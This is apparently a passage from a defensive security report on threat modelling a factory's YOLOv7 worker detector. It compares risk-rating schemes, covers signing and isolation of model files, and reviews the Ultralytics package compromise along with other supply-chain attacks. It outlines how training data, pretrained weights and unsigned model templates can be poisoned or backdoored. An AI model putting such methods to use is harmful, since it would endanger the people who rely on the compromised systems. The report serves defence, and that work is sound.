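| Scenario | Mozilla | Trail of Bits | SecMLOps, likelihood first | SecMLOps, impact first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raised detection threshold | 1= | 1 | 3= | 1= |
| Swapped pretrained file | 1= | 2= | 3= | 1= |
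| Edited manifest | 1= | 2= | 3= | 1= |
| Bought-up image domain | 4 | 5 | 1= | 4= |
| Malformed image | 5 | 4 | 1= | 4= |

The domain and malformed-image scenarios change rank the most, each coming last in one order and joint first in another. The domain scenario ranks high because the matrix puts training photographs and live pictures in the same row. If the team gave training photographs their own row and a likelihood of Low, the domain scenario would drop to last in both SecMLOps orders.

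Mozilla and Trail of Bits also rank the domain and the malformed image in opposite orders. Under Mozilla's thresholds, four days of a small team's time counts as worse than three hours of a stopped plant. A factory manager may well disagree. Answering the question about money, which Mozilla lets analysts skip, would probably settle the order.

The raised threshold ranks first on its own only in the Trail of Bits order, because only that rating takes account of the shared password. Mozilla's method barely considers how easy an attack is. The SecMLOps letter comes from a different system, and the factory knows nothing about that system's passwords.

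On these ratings, the team should start with the threshold, which is first or joint first in three of the four rankings. The repair takes little work, since the team only has to give a personal account to each person who may change the settings and set a narrow range of permitted values. The swapped file and the manifest come next, and the team can deal with them together because both attacks depend on an engineer loading an outside file on the training computer.

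### Likelihood as guesswork

Nobody at the factory knows how often attackers swap model files, so a likelihood rating of Medium may be little more than a guess. Mozilla's analysts keep the discussion of likelihood short because people easily get lost in "what if". But in its general account of risk, Mozilla defines risk as impact times likelihood and considers a reasonably accurate likelihood key to assessing it.

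Mozilla reconciles the two by moving most of the work out of the meeting. Vulnerability scanners and other tools report signs that an attack on a service might succeed, and software combines these reports with the impact levels from the meetings. It makes sense to settle impact in a meeting because it changes slowly, usually when somebody redesigns the service. Likelihood can change whenever somebody discovers a new flaw, so it makes sense to leave that to tools that run all the time.

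Published ratings of likelihood can also look further apart than they are. Microsoft's guide to assessing AI risk includes a sample matrix to help organisations get started:

| Attack | Likelihood | Impact | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning the training data | Low | High | Low |
| Evasion, meaning inputs that mislead the finished model | High | Medium | High |

Zhang and colleagues' High for the image source seems to contradict Microsoft's Low for poisoning. But their row also includes evasion, which Microsoft rates High. Separating the two kinds of attack removes most of the disagreement. (Microsoft offers its ratings as a starting point and doesn't present data behind them.)

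A team can also replace the guess with facts it can check. Microsoft divides likelihood into how available the model is to an attacker and how available attack techniques are. The factory can count how many people know the settings password, list the computers that can reach the inference server, and look up whether any domains in its dataset have expired. Two people who make these checks should get the same answers, although the answers don't yield a probability.

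Leaving out likelihood also has a drawback. In the factory example, it produced a three-way tie for first place, which the team would have had to break.

### Arithmetic with levels

Many teams number their rating levels and multiply them. If Low is 1, Medium is 2 and High is 3, all five factory scenarios score 6 on the SecMLOps ratings. The three that could injure somebody get 2 × 3, and the other two get 3 × 2.

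A bigger problem than ties is that the ranking can depend on how the team numbers its levels. Suppose one fault has a medium likelihood and a medium impact, and another has a low likelihood but could kill someone. If the levels are numbered 1, 2 and 3, the scores are 2 × 2 = 4 and 1 × 3 = 3, so the team fixes the less harmful fault first. If they are numbered 1, 2 and 5, the scores become 4 and 5, and the order reverses even though the team's view of each fault is the same. This happens because the levels are ordinal, which means that they have an order but not the fixed distances that multiplication needs.

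The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the source of many severity scores out of 10, also turns choices into numbers. *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (2024) describes how version 3.1 works. An assessor picks from fixed options for matters such as the attack's complexity, the privileges it needs and its effect on confidentiality, and an equation combines the coefficients of the chosen options. *CORTEX* (2025), which proposes its own way of ranking AI risks, argues that CVSS can't account for risk factors specific to AI. It also cites criticism that the scores serve as a proxy for an organisation's risk and don't properly measure severity.

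Defenders of simple levels can reply that the problem is multiplying the ratings. A team can keep likelihood and impact as separate ratings and decide beforehand which takes priority. For a press that can crush a hand, impact should come first, with likelihood used only to break ties.

### Scores designed for AI systems

*Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) reports that AI has no widely accepted standard for classifying its weaknesses and that existing efforts are incomplete or inconsistent. One of the newest is AIVSS, a scoring system from OWASP, an organisation that publishes guidance on software security. The current version, v0.8, is dated 19 March 2026 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*).

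OWASP designed the scheme for AI agents, which pursue goals and use software tools on their own. It starts from a CVSS 4.0 score and adds to it based on ten traits of the agent, such as acting without human approval, remembering earlier sessions or altering its own code. Each trait counts as 0, 0.5 or 1.

*uplift = (10 − CVSS score) × (sum of the ten traits / 10) × threat multiplier*

*final score = (CVSS score + uplift) × mitigation factor*

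The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. The mitigation factor ranges from 1 for weak or no protection to 0.67 for strong protection, so even strong protection lowers the score by at most a third.

OWASP's worked examples include tampering with data and with software:

| Scenario | CVSS score | Sum of traits | Final score |
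|---|---|---|---|
| An insider poisons the database that a public-relations agent uses as its memory | 5.8 (Medium) | 7.5 | 8.9 (High) |
| Malware on a maintenance laptop feeds false data to an agent that runs a water-treatment plant | 6.9 (Medium) | 7.5 | 9.2 (Critical) |
| A compromised software library takes over the agent's computer | 9.3 (Critical) | 6.5 | 9.7 (Critical) |

For the poisoned database, the uplift is (10 − 5.8) × 0.75 × 0.97 = 3.06. With no mitigation, adding this to 5.8 gives 8.86, which rounds to 8.9.

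The water-treatment example resembles the contractor's laptop at the factory. Suppose the factory's scenario also had a CVSS score of 6.9, but the detector scored only 3 on the ten traits because it has no memory, takes no instructions in ordinary language and can't alter itself. The uplift would be 3.1 × 0.3 × 0.97 = 0.90, and the final score 7.8 (High). The score is lower because the detector is a simpler machine, but the press is no less dangerous. Detectors are outside the scheme's scope, so the lower score is no reason for the team to worry less.

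OWASP warns that its scores are ordinal and should not be averaged. It tells users to treat 9.4 and 9.7 as equal, because both are Critical, but to treat 6.8 and 7.2 as different, because the first is Medium and the second is High. This advice is hard to reconcile with a formula that adds and multiplies the same numbers.

OWASP is also working on a qualitative companion based on decision trees, known as Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization. An assessor answers a series of questions to arrive at an action, without arithmetic. This may be the more useful tool for a small team with one press.

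### The same flaw in different places

In the factory example, the malformed image ranks near the bottom because the control program stops the press when no boxes arrive. If the program let the press run instead, the crash caused by the image could leave a worker unprotected. Under Mozilla's method, the scenario's rating would then rise from Medium to Maximum. In the SecMLOps ratings, it would become High for both likelihood and impact, and would rank first with no ties however the team sorted the scenarios.

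Crighton and colleagues could not have known what kind of control program a user has. They rated the crash Medium, even though their example is an attack on an autonomous vehicle. Their definition of Low severity also refers to what the client considers important, which may differ from what matters at a factory.

A severity rating for shared code is therefore based on a typical user, and each owner has to redo it. This doesn't take much work, because the reviewers have already established what the flaw does and the owner only has to add what would happen next in the building.

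Microsoft (2023) announced a severity classification for AI flaws reported in its products. It rates poisoning of a model or its training data as Critical if the model's decisions affect other users, and as Low if they affect only the attacker. Poisoning here includes tampering with training data, training code, hyperparameters and architecture. Microsoft applies its existing tampering rules to changes made to the weights after training.

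Under that table, the bought-up domain scenario would be rated Critical, since the detector's decisions affect everyone near the press. The table doesn't account for how many pictures the attacker controls, although Microsoft also considers ease of exploitation when it assesses a flaw.

### Injury on a business scale

Mozilla wrote its thresholds for services such as Firefox accounts, where a failure damages reputation or takes up time or money. At the factory, a worker might lose a finger. If only the local paper reported the injury and a small team spent a day and a half dealing with it, a literal reading of the thresholds could give a rating of Medium, with 90 days to fix the cause. The Trail of Bits definition of High severity covers reputational, legal and financial consequences but doesn't mention injury either.

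Microsoft's classification is just as poorly suited to images that cause a trained model to make errors. Microsoft gives its top ratings only to attacks that steal another user's data or perform privileged actions in their name. It treats an attack that only changes the model's output as a content-related issue and assesses it separately. A sticker that hides a worker from the detector would probably be classed as a content-related issue too.

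The business scales capture injuries indirectly and unreliably. Even if every injury brings legal and financial trouble, the size of that trouble depends on who was hurt and who heard about it.

Other scales include physical harm directly. Zhang and colleagues put human injury in their highest impact level. Microsoft's risk guide suggests rating severity as critical wherever physical harm or death is possible. *Risk Management Framework for Machine Learning Security* (Breier, Baldwin and colleagues, 2020) lists loss of life first among possible impacts. Its framework also takes the task's importance into account when weighting confidentiality, integrity and availability, so a factory could give integrity the most weight.

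Mozilla offers its documents partly to help organisations create their own frameworks, so the factory can add a rule to the thresholds that sets the level to Maximum if somebody could be hurt, whether or not a newspaper would report it.

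## Can hashes, signatures and isolation protect the links between trust zones?

The factory's dataset, pretrained model and configuration file all come from the internet, and the YOLOv7 threat model lists no authentication on any connection that starts there. The team can use hashes and signatures to check that a file of any format is the one its publisher released. That file may already have been harmful when it was released, so the team also needs isolation to limit what it can do.

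### Hashes

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short code, called a hash. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one digit in a label file gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file that matches a given SHA-256 hash.

Older functions are weaker. *Trainwreck* (2023), which describes an attack that damages image classifiers through their training data, warns that an attacker may be able to pad poisoned files until their MD5 hashes match the originals. (The known practical attacks on MD5 require the attacker to prepare both files, so they would mostly help a dishonest publisher.)

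A hash is useful only if the team can compare it with a value the attacker can't change. An attacker who takes over a model's download site can replace both the file and the hash published beside it. A hash the team recorded before the attack would reveal the swap.

Even then, as Nesbitt (2026) points out in *Signing is for the bad days*, a recorded hash shows only that the bytes haven't changed since somebody recorded it. The bytes may already have been wrong at that point.

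### Signatures

A digital signature ties a hash to whoever vouches for the file. The publisher creates a secret private key and a public key that anyone may have. Signing software combines the file's hash with the private key to produce the signature, and the factory uses the public key to check that the signature matches the file. An intruder on the download site can replace the file but can't produce a valid signature for the replacement, as long as the private key is stored elsewhere.

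A detector usually comes as several files. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format for signing them together, developed by the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group. The signing tool lists every file with its hash and signs the list, which can include weights, configuration files and datasets. If somebody edits the configuration, its hash no longer matches the list, and if they update the list to match, the signature fails.

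Hashes and signatures protect only the files they cover. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (August 2026) examines the common practice of signing the weights but not the templates and metadata, which people often edit after the signing. The paper's attack works through those unsigned files. Signing the whole release and checking it whenever the model runs would prevent the attack, but publishers on open model sites rarely do this.

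Sigstore, a system for signing software, lets publishers sign by logging in to an existing account instead of looking after a long-lived key. According to *Sentry* (2025), it also records identities and signatures in a transparency log, which anyone checking a file can consult. The factory still has to specify whose signature it expects, because an attacker can validly sign a malicious model under their own name.

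A stolen account is harder to defend against. Nesbitt (2026) explains in *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* that a software registry's own signature shows only that a download matches what somebody uploaded. If an attacker uploads a release with a stolen access token, the registry signs it like any other.

### Provenance records

A provenance record is a signed statement of where a file came from and how it was made. For software, it can name the source repository, the exact code version and the automated process that built the file. A user who accepts only files built by the project's normal process would reject a release that an attacker built on a laptop. But if the attacker has taken over the build process itself, the record will look genuine.

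For training data, the NSA and its partners recommend a signed, append-only ledger. The creator signs the original data, and anyone who changes it signs the new version. If the ledger's database fails its certificate check before a training run, the team should abort the run and look for changes.

At the factory, such a ledger would show which account deleted the box around a worker, but not whether the deletion was a correction or sabotage. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) describes the same limit for a finished model. Hashing the training record can prove which data went into the model, but somebody still has to check the data for manipulation.

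### From download to deployment

The team can combine these checks as follows:

| Stage | Check | What a pass proves | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset archive arrives | Compare its hash with one the maintainer publishes on a separate site | It is the archive that the maintainer released | The maintainer's labels |
| Pretrained model arrives | Verify the publisher's signature | The publisher's key or account signed these bytes | The publisher planted a backdoor, or somebody stole the key |
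| Configuration file arrives from another project | A second engineer reviews it, then the team signs it | Nobody has changed it since the review | The reviewer missed something |
| Training starts | Compare all stored files with the team's signed list | Nobody has altered them on the disk | A library damages the images after loading them |
| Team releases the exported model | Sign the model, class names and thresholds together | The team approved this combination | The export changed the model |
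| Inference server starts | Verify the team's signature | The server has the approved files | An environment variable overrides a setting |

The team should keep its signing key off the training computer, because code hidden in a download could otherwise use the key to sign an altered model.

The export needs separate attention because it produces a new file, which the publisher's signature doesn't cover. Liu and Tsai (2026) measured the same gap for language models in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*. Many people run these models in quantized form, with the weights rounded to fewer bits so that the model fits on a smaller computer. Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the 200 most-downloaded repositories in GGUF, a popular format for quantized models. The other two contained no model file.

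None of the 198 recorded the full software environment used for the conversion, so an outsider could not get an identical file just by following the record. The source weights and any calibration data were available in 148 cases. Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce eight files from four well-documented repositories. Using only the published information, they reproduced none of the files in the 4-bit Q4_K_M format. When they added a compiler setting and, for some models, the rounding recipe for each array, seven of the eight files came out identical on one type of processor and five on another.

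The person who converts a model could sign the result, but a dishonest converter's signature on a backdoored file would also be valid. The factory does its own conversion, so it can check the result by exporting the model on two computers with the same software and comparing the hashes. If the hashes match, an intruder could have tampered with the conversion only by altering both exports in the same way.

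If the hashes don't match, the cause may be a harmless difference in how the computers handle decimal numbers, and the team has to compare the models' graphs and outputs instead. An export without quantization involves less rounding and may be easier to reproduce, though Liu and Tsai didn't test detectors.

### Datasets made of links

For a dataset that consists of web links, the maintainer can publish a hash of each image, and the download tool can discard any image that doesn't match its hash. This stops the buyer of an expired domain from substituting other images, provided the maintainer recorded the hashes before the domain was sold.

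Checking hashes also discards many good images, because resizing or re-encoding an image changes its hash. In 2023, strict checking of CC-3M would have discarded 62% of the images still online, presumably almost all of them harmless, and left a third of the original dataset.

A perceptual hash gives similar codes to pictures that look alike, so it tolerates small changes. Carlini and colleagues advise against relying on it, because an attacker can adjust a poisoned picture until its perceptual hash matches the original's. They added an optional SHA-256 check to img2dataset, the tool behind 75% of the requests to the domains they bought. Users who care more about dataset size may prefer to leave the check off.

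The NSA and its partners suggest that maintainers periodically download their images again and review any that have changed. In CC-3M, 1.8 million images had changed by 2023, so a person reviewing one per second would need 500 hours.

The factory needs far fewer images, so it can download them once, check a sample and keep its own copy with its own hashes. After that, a new domain owner can't affect the training data, but the copy still includes any image that an attacker replaced before the download.

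### Adoption in 2025 and 2026

The tools for signing models are new. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first full version of OpenSSF's signing software in April 2025, and the OMS format followed in June. By July, OpenSSF's *Google Secures Machine Learning Models with sigstore* (2025) reported that two model-sharing sites, NVIDIA's NGC and Google's Kaggle, had integrated the format. Integration makes signing possible on those sites, but it doesn't show how many models are signed or how many users check the signatures.

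Records of what went into a model are less developed. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a voluntary list of the minimum contents of a bill of materials, or inventory of components, for an AI system. The list includes a hash of each model and dataset, the origin of the data, how people labelled it, and a signature by the inventory's author. The group says an inventory isn't enough by itself and has to feed into other tools, such as vulnerability scanners.

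Many publishers don't disclose what their models were built from. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found that only 7.1% of 1.92 million Hugging Face models had metadata naming their training datasets, and 29.6% had metadata naming the model they started from. A factory that downloads a model without this metadata may be unable to identify its training dataset, let alone check the dataset's hash.

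For *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) used an OWASP tool to generate inventories for 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. All the required fields were complete, but they cover little more than the structure needed to identify a model. Details such as limitations and safety risks were sparse or missing. Because the researchers generated the inventories themselves, the study measures what publishers' pages contain, not how many publishers issue an inventory.

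Official advice has expanded from data to the whole AI supply chain. The NSA's May 2025 guidance concerns data, and its recommendations include signatures designed to resist forgery by future quantum computers. According to CADE's *NSA issues guidance on AI supply chain risks and cybersecurity vulnerabilities*, the NSA released a broader guide in March 2026. That guide, NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, also covers models, software, hardware and outside services, and has the backing of agencies from eight countries. It warns that hashes and signatures verify data only against its source and can't reveal changes made before publication. Its other advice includes quarantining outside data on isolated systems and keeping a registry of approved model versions.

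### Loading files in isolation

Converting a downloaded .pt file to safetensors normally means loading the pickle first, which may run hidden code. The team can do this on a machine where the code has little to steal:

1. An engineer downloads the file and records its hash.
2. A separate process opens the file. It has no network access, no passwords and no access to the training photographs.
3. The process writes the weights to a safetensors file and stops.
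4. The engineer deletes the process's working environment and copies only the safetensors file to the training computer.

Hidden code in step 2 can't send anything to its author. It could alter the weights as they are written to the new file, but its author could have altered them beforehand. In the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, by contrast, the attacker's code ran where it could collect credentials.

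Isolation takes work to set up and use. For example, YOLOv7 downloads missing weights and datasets automatically. This fails without a network, so an engineer has to fetch them in advance.

Training is harder to isolate than conversion because it usually needs a graphics processor. According to the March 2026 guide, the drivers and firmware of specialised AI processors add to the attack surface. An isolated process also shares an operating system with the rest of the computer, and a flaw in that system could let malicious code escape. A separate computer is safer, but somebody has to buy and maintain it.

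### Separate networks and read-only settings

The exported model needs protection on its way to the plant. Many servers fetch packaged software from stores called container registries. In *Silent Sabotage*, Oliveira and Fiser of the security company Trend Micro report finding 8,817 registries on the public internet that should have been private but required no login. The servers' responses suggested that about 70% accepted uploads. Another researcher had actually uploaded harmless packages to 3,719 of 4,569 such registries.

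Oliveira and Fiser also found 1,453 AI models in exposed registries, almost half of them in ONNX format, which has no built-in check for tampering. In a mock-up, they took a model out of a registry, altered it and put it back for the next server to fetch.

The factory can prevent this by blocking computers on the office network from writing to the inference server. An engineer places each signed release in a single transfer folder, and the server fetches and verifies it. But security updates have to take the same route, so they may arrive late. Engineers who get tired of the procedure may also go back to using USB sticks.

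The settings can be part of the signed release, in a folder that the detection program can read but not change. A contractor who knows the password to the settings page could then no longer raise the threshold from 0.25 to 0.50. But a supervisor with good reason to lower it after a near miss would also have to wait for an engineer to sign a new release.

The team also has to decide what happens when a check fails. If the server refuses to start and the control program stops the press, nobody gets hurt, but anyone who can damage a single byte of the release can halt production.

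Several scenarios remain open or only partly covered:

| Scenario | Hashes and signatures | Isolation |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder swaps the pretrained file at its host | Detect it, if the hash or key comes from elsewhere | Contains hidden code, but not a backdoor in the weights |
| The model's original trainer planted a backdoor | Accept it | No effect |
| A copied manifest contained a command from the start | Accept it | Limits what the command can reach |
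| Labelling supplier deletes boxes before delivery | Accept it, though a signature identifies the supplier | No effect |
| Somebody raises the threshold on the server | Detect it at the next check | Read-only settings prevent it, unless the person has administrator rights |
| Contractor's laptop replaces the camera | No effect, unless the camera signs its video | Prevents it if the laptop can't reach the camera's network |
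| Somebody turns the camera to face a wall | No effect | No effect |

The start-of-shift test wouldn't reveal the turned camera either, because it uses saved photographs rather than the camera's live image. To detect a turned camera, somebody has to stand at a marked spot in front of the idle press and check that the detector reports a person.

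## How well do these threat models anticipate real flaws and attacks?

The last of Shostack's four questions is whether the threat modellers did a good job. The YOLOv7 threat model can be tested against the code review that began five days after the threat modelling ended, and against an attack on a different YOLO package eighteen months later. Both tests are imperfect, because the threat model guided the code review and the attack hit software that the consultants had not examined.

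### Twelve findings against thirteen scenarios

The table pairs each finding with the closest scenario. The matches are judgements, and another reader could reasonably match one or two of them differently.

| Finding | Severity | Closest scenario | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Shell commands built from folder and branch names | High | Local attacker exploits a flaw in YOLOv7 | Partial: nothing about names |
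| 2. Pickle loading | High | Insider tampers with a model already on the disk | Poor: the finding is about a downloaded file |
| 3. Python text in the architecture file | High | Code in a configuration file | Close |
| 4. Python text inside a pretrained model | High | Insider tampers with a model already on the disk | Poor, for the same reason |
| 5. Shell commands in the manifest and options | High | Code in a configuration file | Close |
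| 6. Unencrypted dataset download | Low | Attacker alters data during an HTTP download | Close |
| 7. Weak check of YouTube addresses | Low | Data source serves an altered copy | Partial: the video goes to a finished model |
| 8. Zip bomb | Low | Local attacker exploits a flaw through a configuration file | Partial: it fills the disk and runs no code |
| 9. Crafted images crash the inference software | Medium | Malformed image exploits a flaw | Partial: different actor and component |
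| 10. Exported model differs from the original | Medium | None | None |
| 11. No test suite | Informational | Not a threat in itself | – |
| 12. Invalid image size crashes the detection script | Low | Local attacker exploits a flaw in YOLOv7 | Partial: nothing about image size |

Excluding finding 11, three findings match a scenario closely, five match in part, and three match poorly or not at all. A scenario like "a local attacker exploits a flaw in YOLOv7" is too broad to help a reviewer decide where to look, although it covers almost any flaw and a generous reader could use it to count all eleven findings as matches.

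Even the close matches are weaker evidence than they seem, because the reviewers had used the scenarios to decide where to look and so were more likely to find flaws there. They also ran automatic searches over the whole codebase. Crighton and colleagues credit finding 2, one of the most serious flaws, to search rules that Trail of Bits had written to detect misuse of machine-learning software, so it was found without a scenario that described it.

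About eight of the thirteen scenarios, including the expired domain, the hijacked preprocessing library and the malicious contributor, correspond to no finding in the review of YOLOv7's code. A code review can't show whether somebody will buy a domain or take over a library, so the lack of a finding doesn't make these scenarios false alarms.

### Downloaded weights and live images

Findings 2, 4 and 10 all involve a victim downloading a model that an attacker prepared, but no scenario starts that way. This may be because the list of actors includes a source of images and a source of software libraries, but no source of models. An analyst who paired connections with actors would have had no actor to match with a malicious .pt file.

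Live images are similarly missing from the connections table, and no scenario covers the end user. The component table does include an inference client, though, which is a program that sends pictures to the inference server. The malformed-image scenario lists the source of the image data as the actor and YOLOv7's own scripts as the target.

Finding 9 is an example of this gap. Before contacting the server, the client shrinks each image to fit the network's square input. For a factory frame of 1,280 by 720 pixels and an input of 640 by 640, it calculates 640 / 1,280 = 0.5 and 640 / 720 = 0.89, then scales by the smaller ratio. The result is a 640 by 360 image with grey bars above and below. If an image has a width of 0, the first division fails and the program stops. The function that scales the boxes back to the original image also divides without checking for zero.

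Crighton and colleagues say this halts the inference server, although the functions they show run in the client. The difference matters little at the factory, because no boxes reach the press either way.

These omissions did limited harm in 2023 because the reviewers' own list of questions included whether a malicious model file could exploit the system, and they examined the inference code by hand. A less experienced team working only from the scenario table might not have asked that question or examined the code.

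### Branch names, image sizes and missing tests

Finding 1 looks minor, but it resembles how the attacker got into Ultralytics in 2024. YOLOv7 uses Git, a version-control program, to identify which version of the code it is running. It inserts the name of a folder or branch (a line of development within a project) into a command and passes it to the shell, the program that interprets typed commands. If the name itself contains a command, the shell may run that too.

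The code has seven such calls. The difficulty is High because the attacker still has to get the victim to use the malicious name. The fix is to pass the parts of the command separately and without a shell, so that nothing in the name is run as a command.

Finding 12, the crash from an invalid image size, is a plain bug. The detection script corrects the size but then passes the original size to the traced model.

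Crighton and colleagues found that YOLOv7 had no unit tests, which run small pieces of code on chosen inputs (finding 11). They think such tests could have prevented several of the flaws, including finding 9. In their example, a programmer accidentally brings back an old flaw, no test catches it, and an attacker who has been watching the code exploits it. They rated finding 11 only Informational, but something very close to their example happened at Ultralytics.

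### The Ultralytics compromise

In December 2024 an attacker put a cryptominer, which uses other people's computers to earn cryptocurrency, into the Ultralytics package. Programmers install the package from the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public site for Python libraries. It had about 61 million downloads at the time, according to *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer* (Schulz, Tracey and colleagues, 2024).

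The attack began with a flaw that Ultralytics had already fixed once. A researcher reported it on 14 August 2024 and the company repaired it the same day, but a later version brought it back on 24 August, according to Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* (2024). The first round then went roughly like this:

1. Ultralytics used GitHub Actions, a service that runs a project's automated tasks. One task started whenever an outsider proposed a change to the code, and it ran with the project's own permissions.
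2. The task put the name of the outsider's branch into a shell command. The attacker chose a branch name that the shell would run as a command.
3. The attacker's code couldn't reach the publishing credentials directly, as Nesbitt explains in *GitHub Actions is the weakest link* (2026). It altered the build cache instead, a store of files that the project reuses to save time.
4. The legitimate release task later restored the altered cache and built the miner into the package.

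The maintainers removed the first malicious release and published another, which also contained the miner. Two clean releases followed, 8.3.43 and 8.3.44.

In the second round, the attacker uploaded two more releases directly, without going through the build system again. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* traces these uploads to an API token, a long-lived password for publishing releases, that nobody had revoked. The token was possibly left over from before Ultralytics switched to short-lived credentials.

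| Release | On PyPI (UTC) | Route | What the added code did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.3.41 | 4 December 20:51 to 5 December 09:15 | Build cache | Ran a miner when a program created a YOLO model |
| 8.3.42 | 5 December 12:47 to 13:47 | Build cache | The same |
| 8.3.45 | 7 December 01:41 to 10:08 | Publishing token | Sent out environment variables and a list of files |
| 8.3.46 | 7 December 02:27 to 10:09 | Publishing token | Ran a miner on Linux computers |

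At least one malicious release was available for nearly 22 hours in total. Schulz and colleagues found the web pages that collected environment variables from computers running release 8.3.45. The page for Linux reached its limit of 100 requests in 43 seconds. Those requests came from only 24 internet addresses, many of which belonged to automated build systems. Nobody can tell from the requests how many computers installed the release. Environment variables often contain passwords and access keys, so this release may have done more damage than the cryptocurrency miners.

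Security scanners also flagged several Ultralytics model files on Hugging Face around this time. Schulz and colleagues concluded that these were false alarms and that the attacker had changed only Python code.

### What the release records showed

Ultralytics' automated releases came with attestations, which are signed provenance records. The first two malicious releases had valid attestations, so investigators could rule out a stolen token for that round and concentrate on the source code and the build. According to Socket, the signed timestamp and source reference supported the theory of a poisoned cache.

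The second two releases had no attestations, and there was no matching activity in the source repository. That pointed to the token.

A factory that accepted only attested releases would have blocked the second round of malicious releases but installed the first, so the previous section's warning about a compromised build process applied in practice. PyPA Advisory Database's *PYSEC-2024-154* (2024) records that the malicious code was in the files on PyPI and not in the GitHub repository, so comparing the package with the public source code would have been more useful than checking attestations. A user reported such a difference at 05:34 on 5 December, nearly four hours before the first release was removed.

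### Did the 2023 threat model anticipate it?

The threat model anticipates the miner attack in outline. In one scenario, an attacker gets malicious code into YOLOv7 or a library it depends on and gains control of the computer. The connections table also lists libraries downloaded from the internet over HTTPS with no authentication, which is how the miner reached its victims, rather than through a dataset, a model file or a detector's configuration file.

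The scenario doesn't cover how the attacker would get in, because the consultants had put the security of third-party libraries out of scope. A team that used Ultralytics in 2024 could have learned from the threat model that a hijacked library was dangerous, but not that an attacker could hijack one through a branch name.

Crighton and colleagues' advice to keep libraries as up to date as possible would also have worked badly here, because a team that always installed the newest release on the day it appeared was the most likely to get the miner. They also suggest pip-audit, which checks installed packages against published security advisories, but the official advisory came out on 10 December, three days after the last malicious release was gone.

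The advice is reasonable, since old versions accumulate known flaws. PyPI recommends that projects lock their own dependencies to exact versions with checksums. The factory could do the same and wait, say, two weeks before moving to a new version, unless that version fixes an urgent problem. This would have avoided all four releases.

### Later attacks on software suppliers

Nesbitt describes several later attacks that exploited GitHub Actions. None of them hit a computer-vision library:

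- In March 2025 an attacker altered tj-actions, a component that 23,000 repositories used, and it printed their secrets in public logs.
- In August 2025 malicious releases of the build tool nx searched programmers' computers for the credentials of AI coding assistants. The attack briefly made more than 5,000 private repositories public.
- In February and March 2026 an attacker compromised Trivy, itself a security scanner, twice in three weeks. The second time, the attacker redirected 76 of its 77 old version labels to malicious code, so even users who had chosen an old version by its label were exposed.
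- In April 2026 a two-day-old account left a comment on a proposed change to elementary-data, a data package. Ten minutes later a malicious release was on PyPI.

The Trivy case is a reason to lock a version by its hash and not by its label.

A free tool called zizmor flags the vulnerable workflow behind each of these attacks. Nesbitt had run it on the projects behind every package on PyPI and had a warning about elementary-data three weeks before the attack. That warning anticipated the attack better than any general threat scenario does. But he also found that 91% of the packages that use other people's components refer to at least one by a label its owner can move. With so many warnings, it would have been hard to predict which project an attacker would choose.

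The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face began with a malicious dataset, but the attack targeted the software that processed the dataset.

### How many threats people find

One threat model and one attack are too few to judge the method, so researchers have also tested it with many people at once. They measure the precision and recall of the threats that participants identify.

In *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen observed 57 master's students applying STRIDE to a newspaper publishing system. The students worked in teams, guided by a catalogue of possible threats. Security experts decided which of each team's threats were correct and which catalogue entries the team had overlooked.

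| | First two years | Third year |
|---|---|---|
| Students (teams) | 41 (10) | 16 (4) |
| Login and access controls in the system | No | Yes |
| Average elements in the diagram | 14.3 | 47.25 |
| Average hours per team | 25.1 | 73.75 |
| Correct threats per hour of analysis | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| Precision | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Recall | 0.36 | 0.31 |

The teams overlooked about two thirds of the threats, and roughly one in five of the threats they reported were wrong. In the first two years, there was no link between the hours a team spent and the number of correct threats it found. One team found 53 threats and overlooked 2, while another found 8 and overlooked 52. The students rated the steps as easy or of normal difficulty and seemed unaware of how much they had missed.

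The recall figure depends on a catalogue of every threat that could apply, including some that might never matter, so missing 64% of the catalogue doesn't mean missing 64% of the attacks that will happen. The students were also beginners, though they had more training than the two hours that most practitioners at Microsoft reportedly received.

Professionals may make fewer outright mistakes but still leave out details that readers need. In *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (2019), a case study with experts from the car industry, one team documented 27 threats and another documented 13. The researchers judged none of them incorrect, but 15 of the first team's threats gave too little information because they lacked an attack scenario or a specific vulnerability. The first team therefore had 12 clearly correct threats, and the second team had 13.

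### How language models compare

A language model can produce a long list of threats in minutes, but tests of how good these lists are have produced conflicting results. In *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*, Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026) used two applications deliberately built with 70 flaws in total. They gave the same diagrams and descriptions to their own tool, ThreMoLIA, which ran on GPT-5, and to Microsoft's older tool, which works from fixed lists of threats.

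ThreMoLIA's best results covered 65 of the 70 flaws (93%), compared with 39 (56%) for Microsoft's tool. The larger application, a mock bank, had 63 of the flaws. ThreMoLIA covered 46 of these from the basic description, 54 with one extra round of documentation, and 58 when the researchers merged two runs. Microsoft's tool missed all ten flaws in the bank's AI customer support, and fixed lists of threats may also miss flaws in a computer vision detector.

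The result looks better than it should for several reasons. The researchers built one of the two tools and compared its merged runs with a single run of the other. They didn't count false positives, so a tool that listed every conceivable threat would score 100%. GPT-5's training data might also have included these public applications, although the researchers renamed them to make them harder to recognise.

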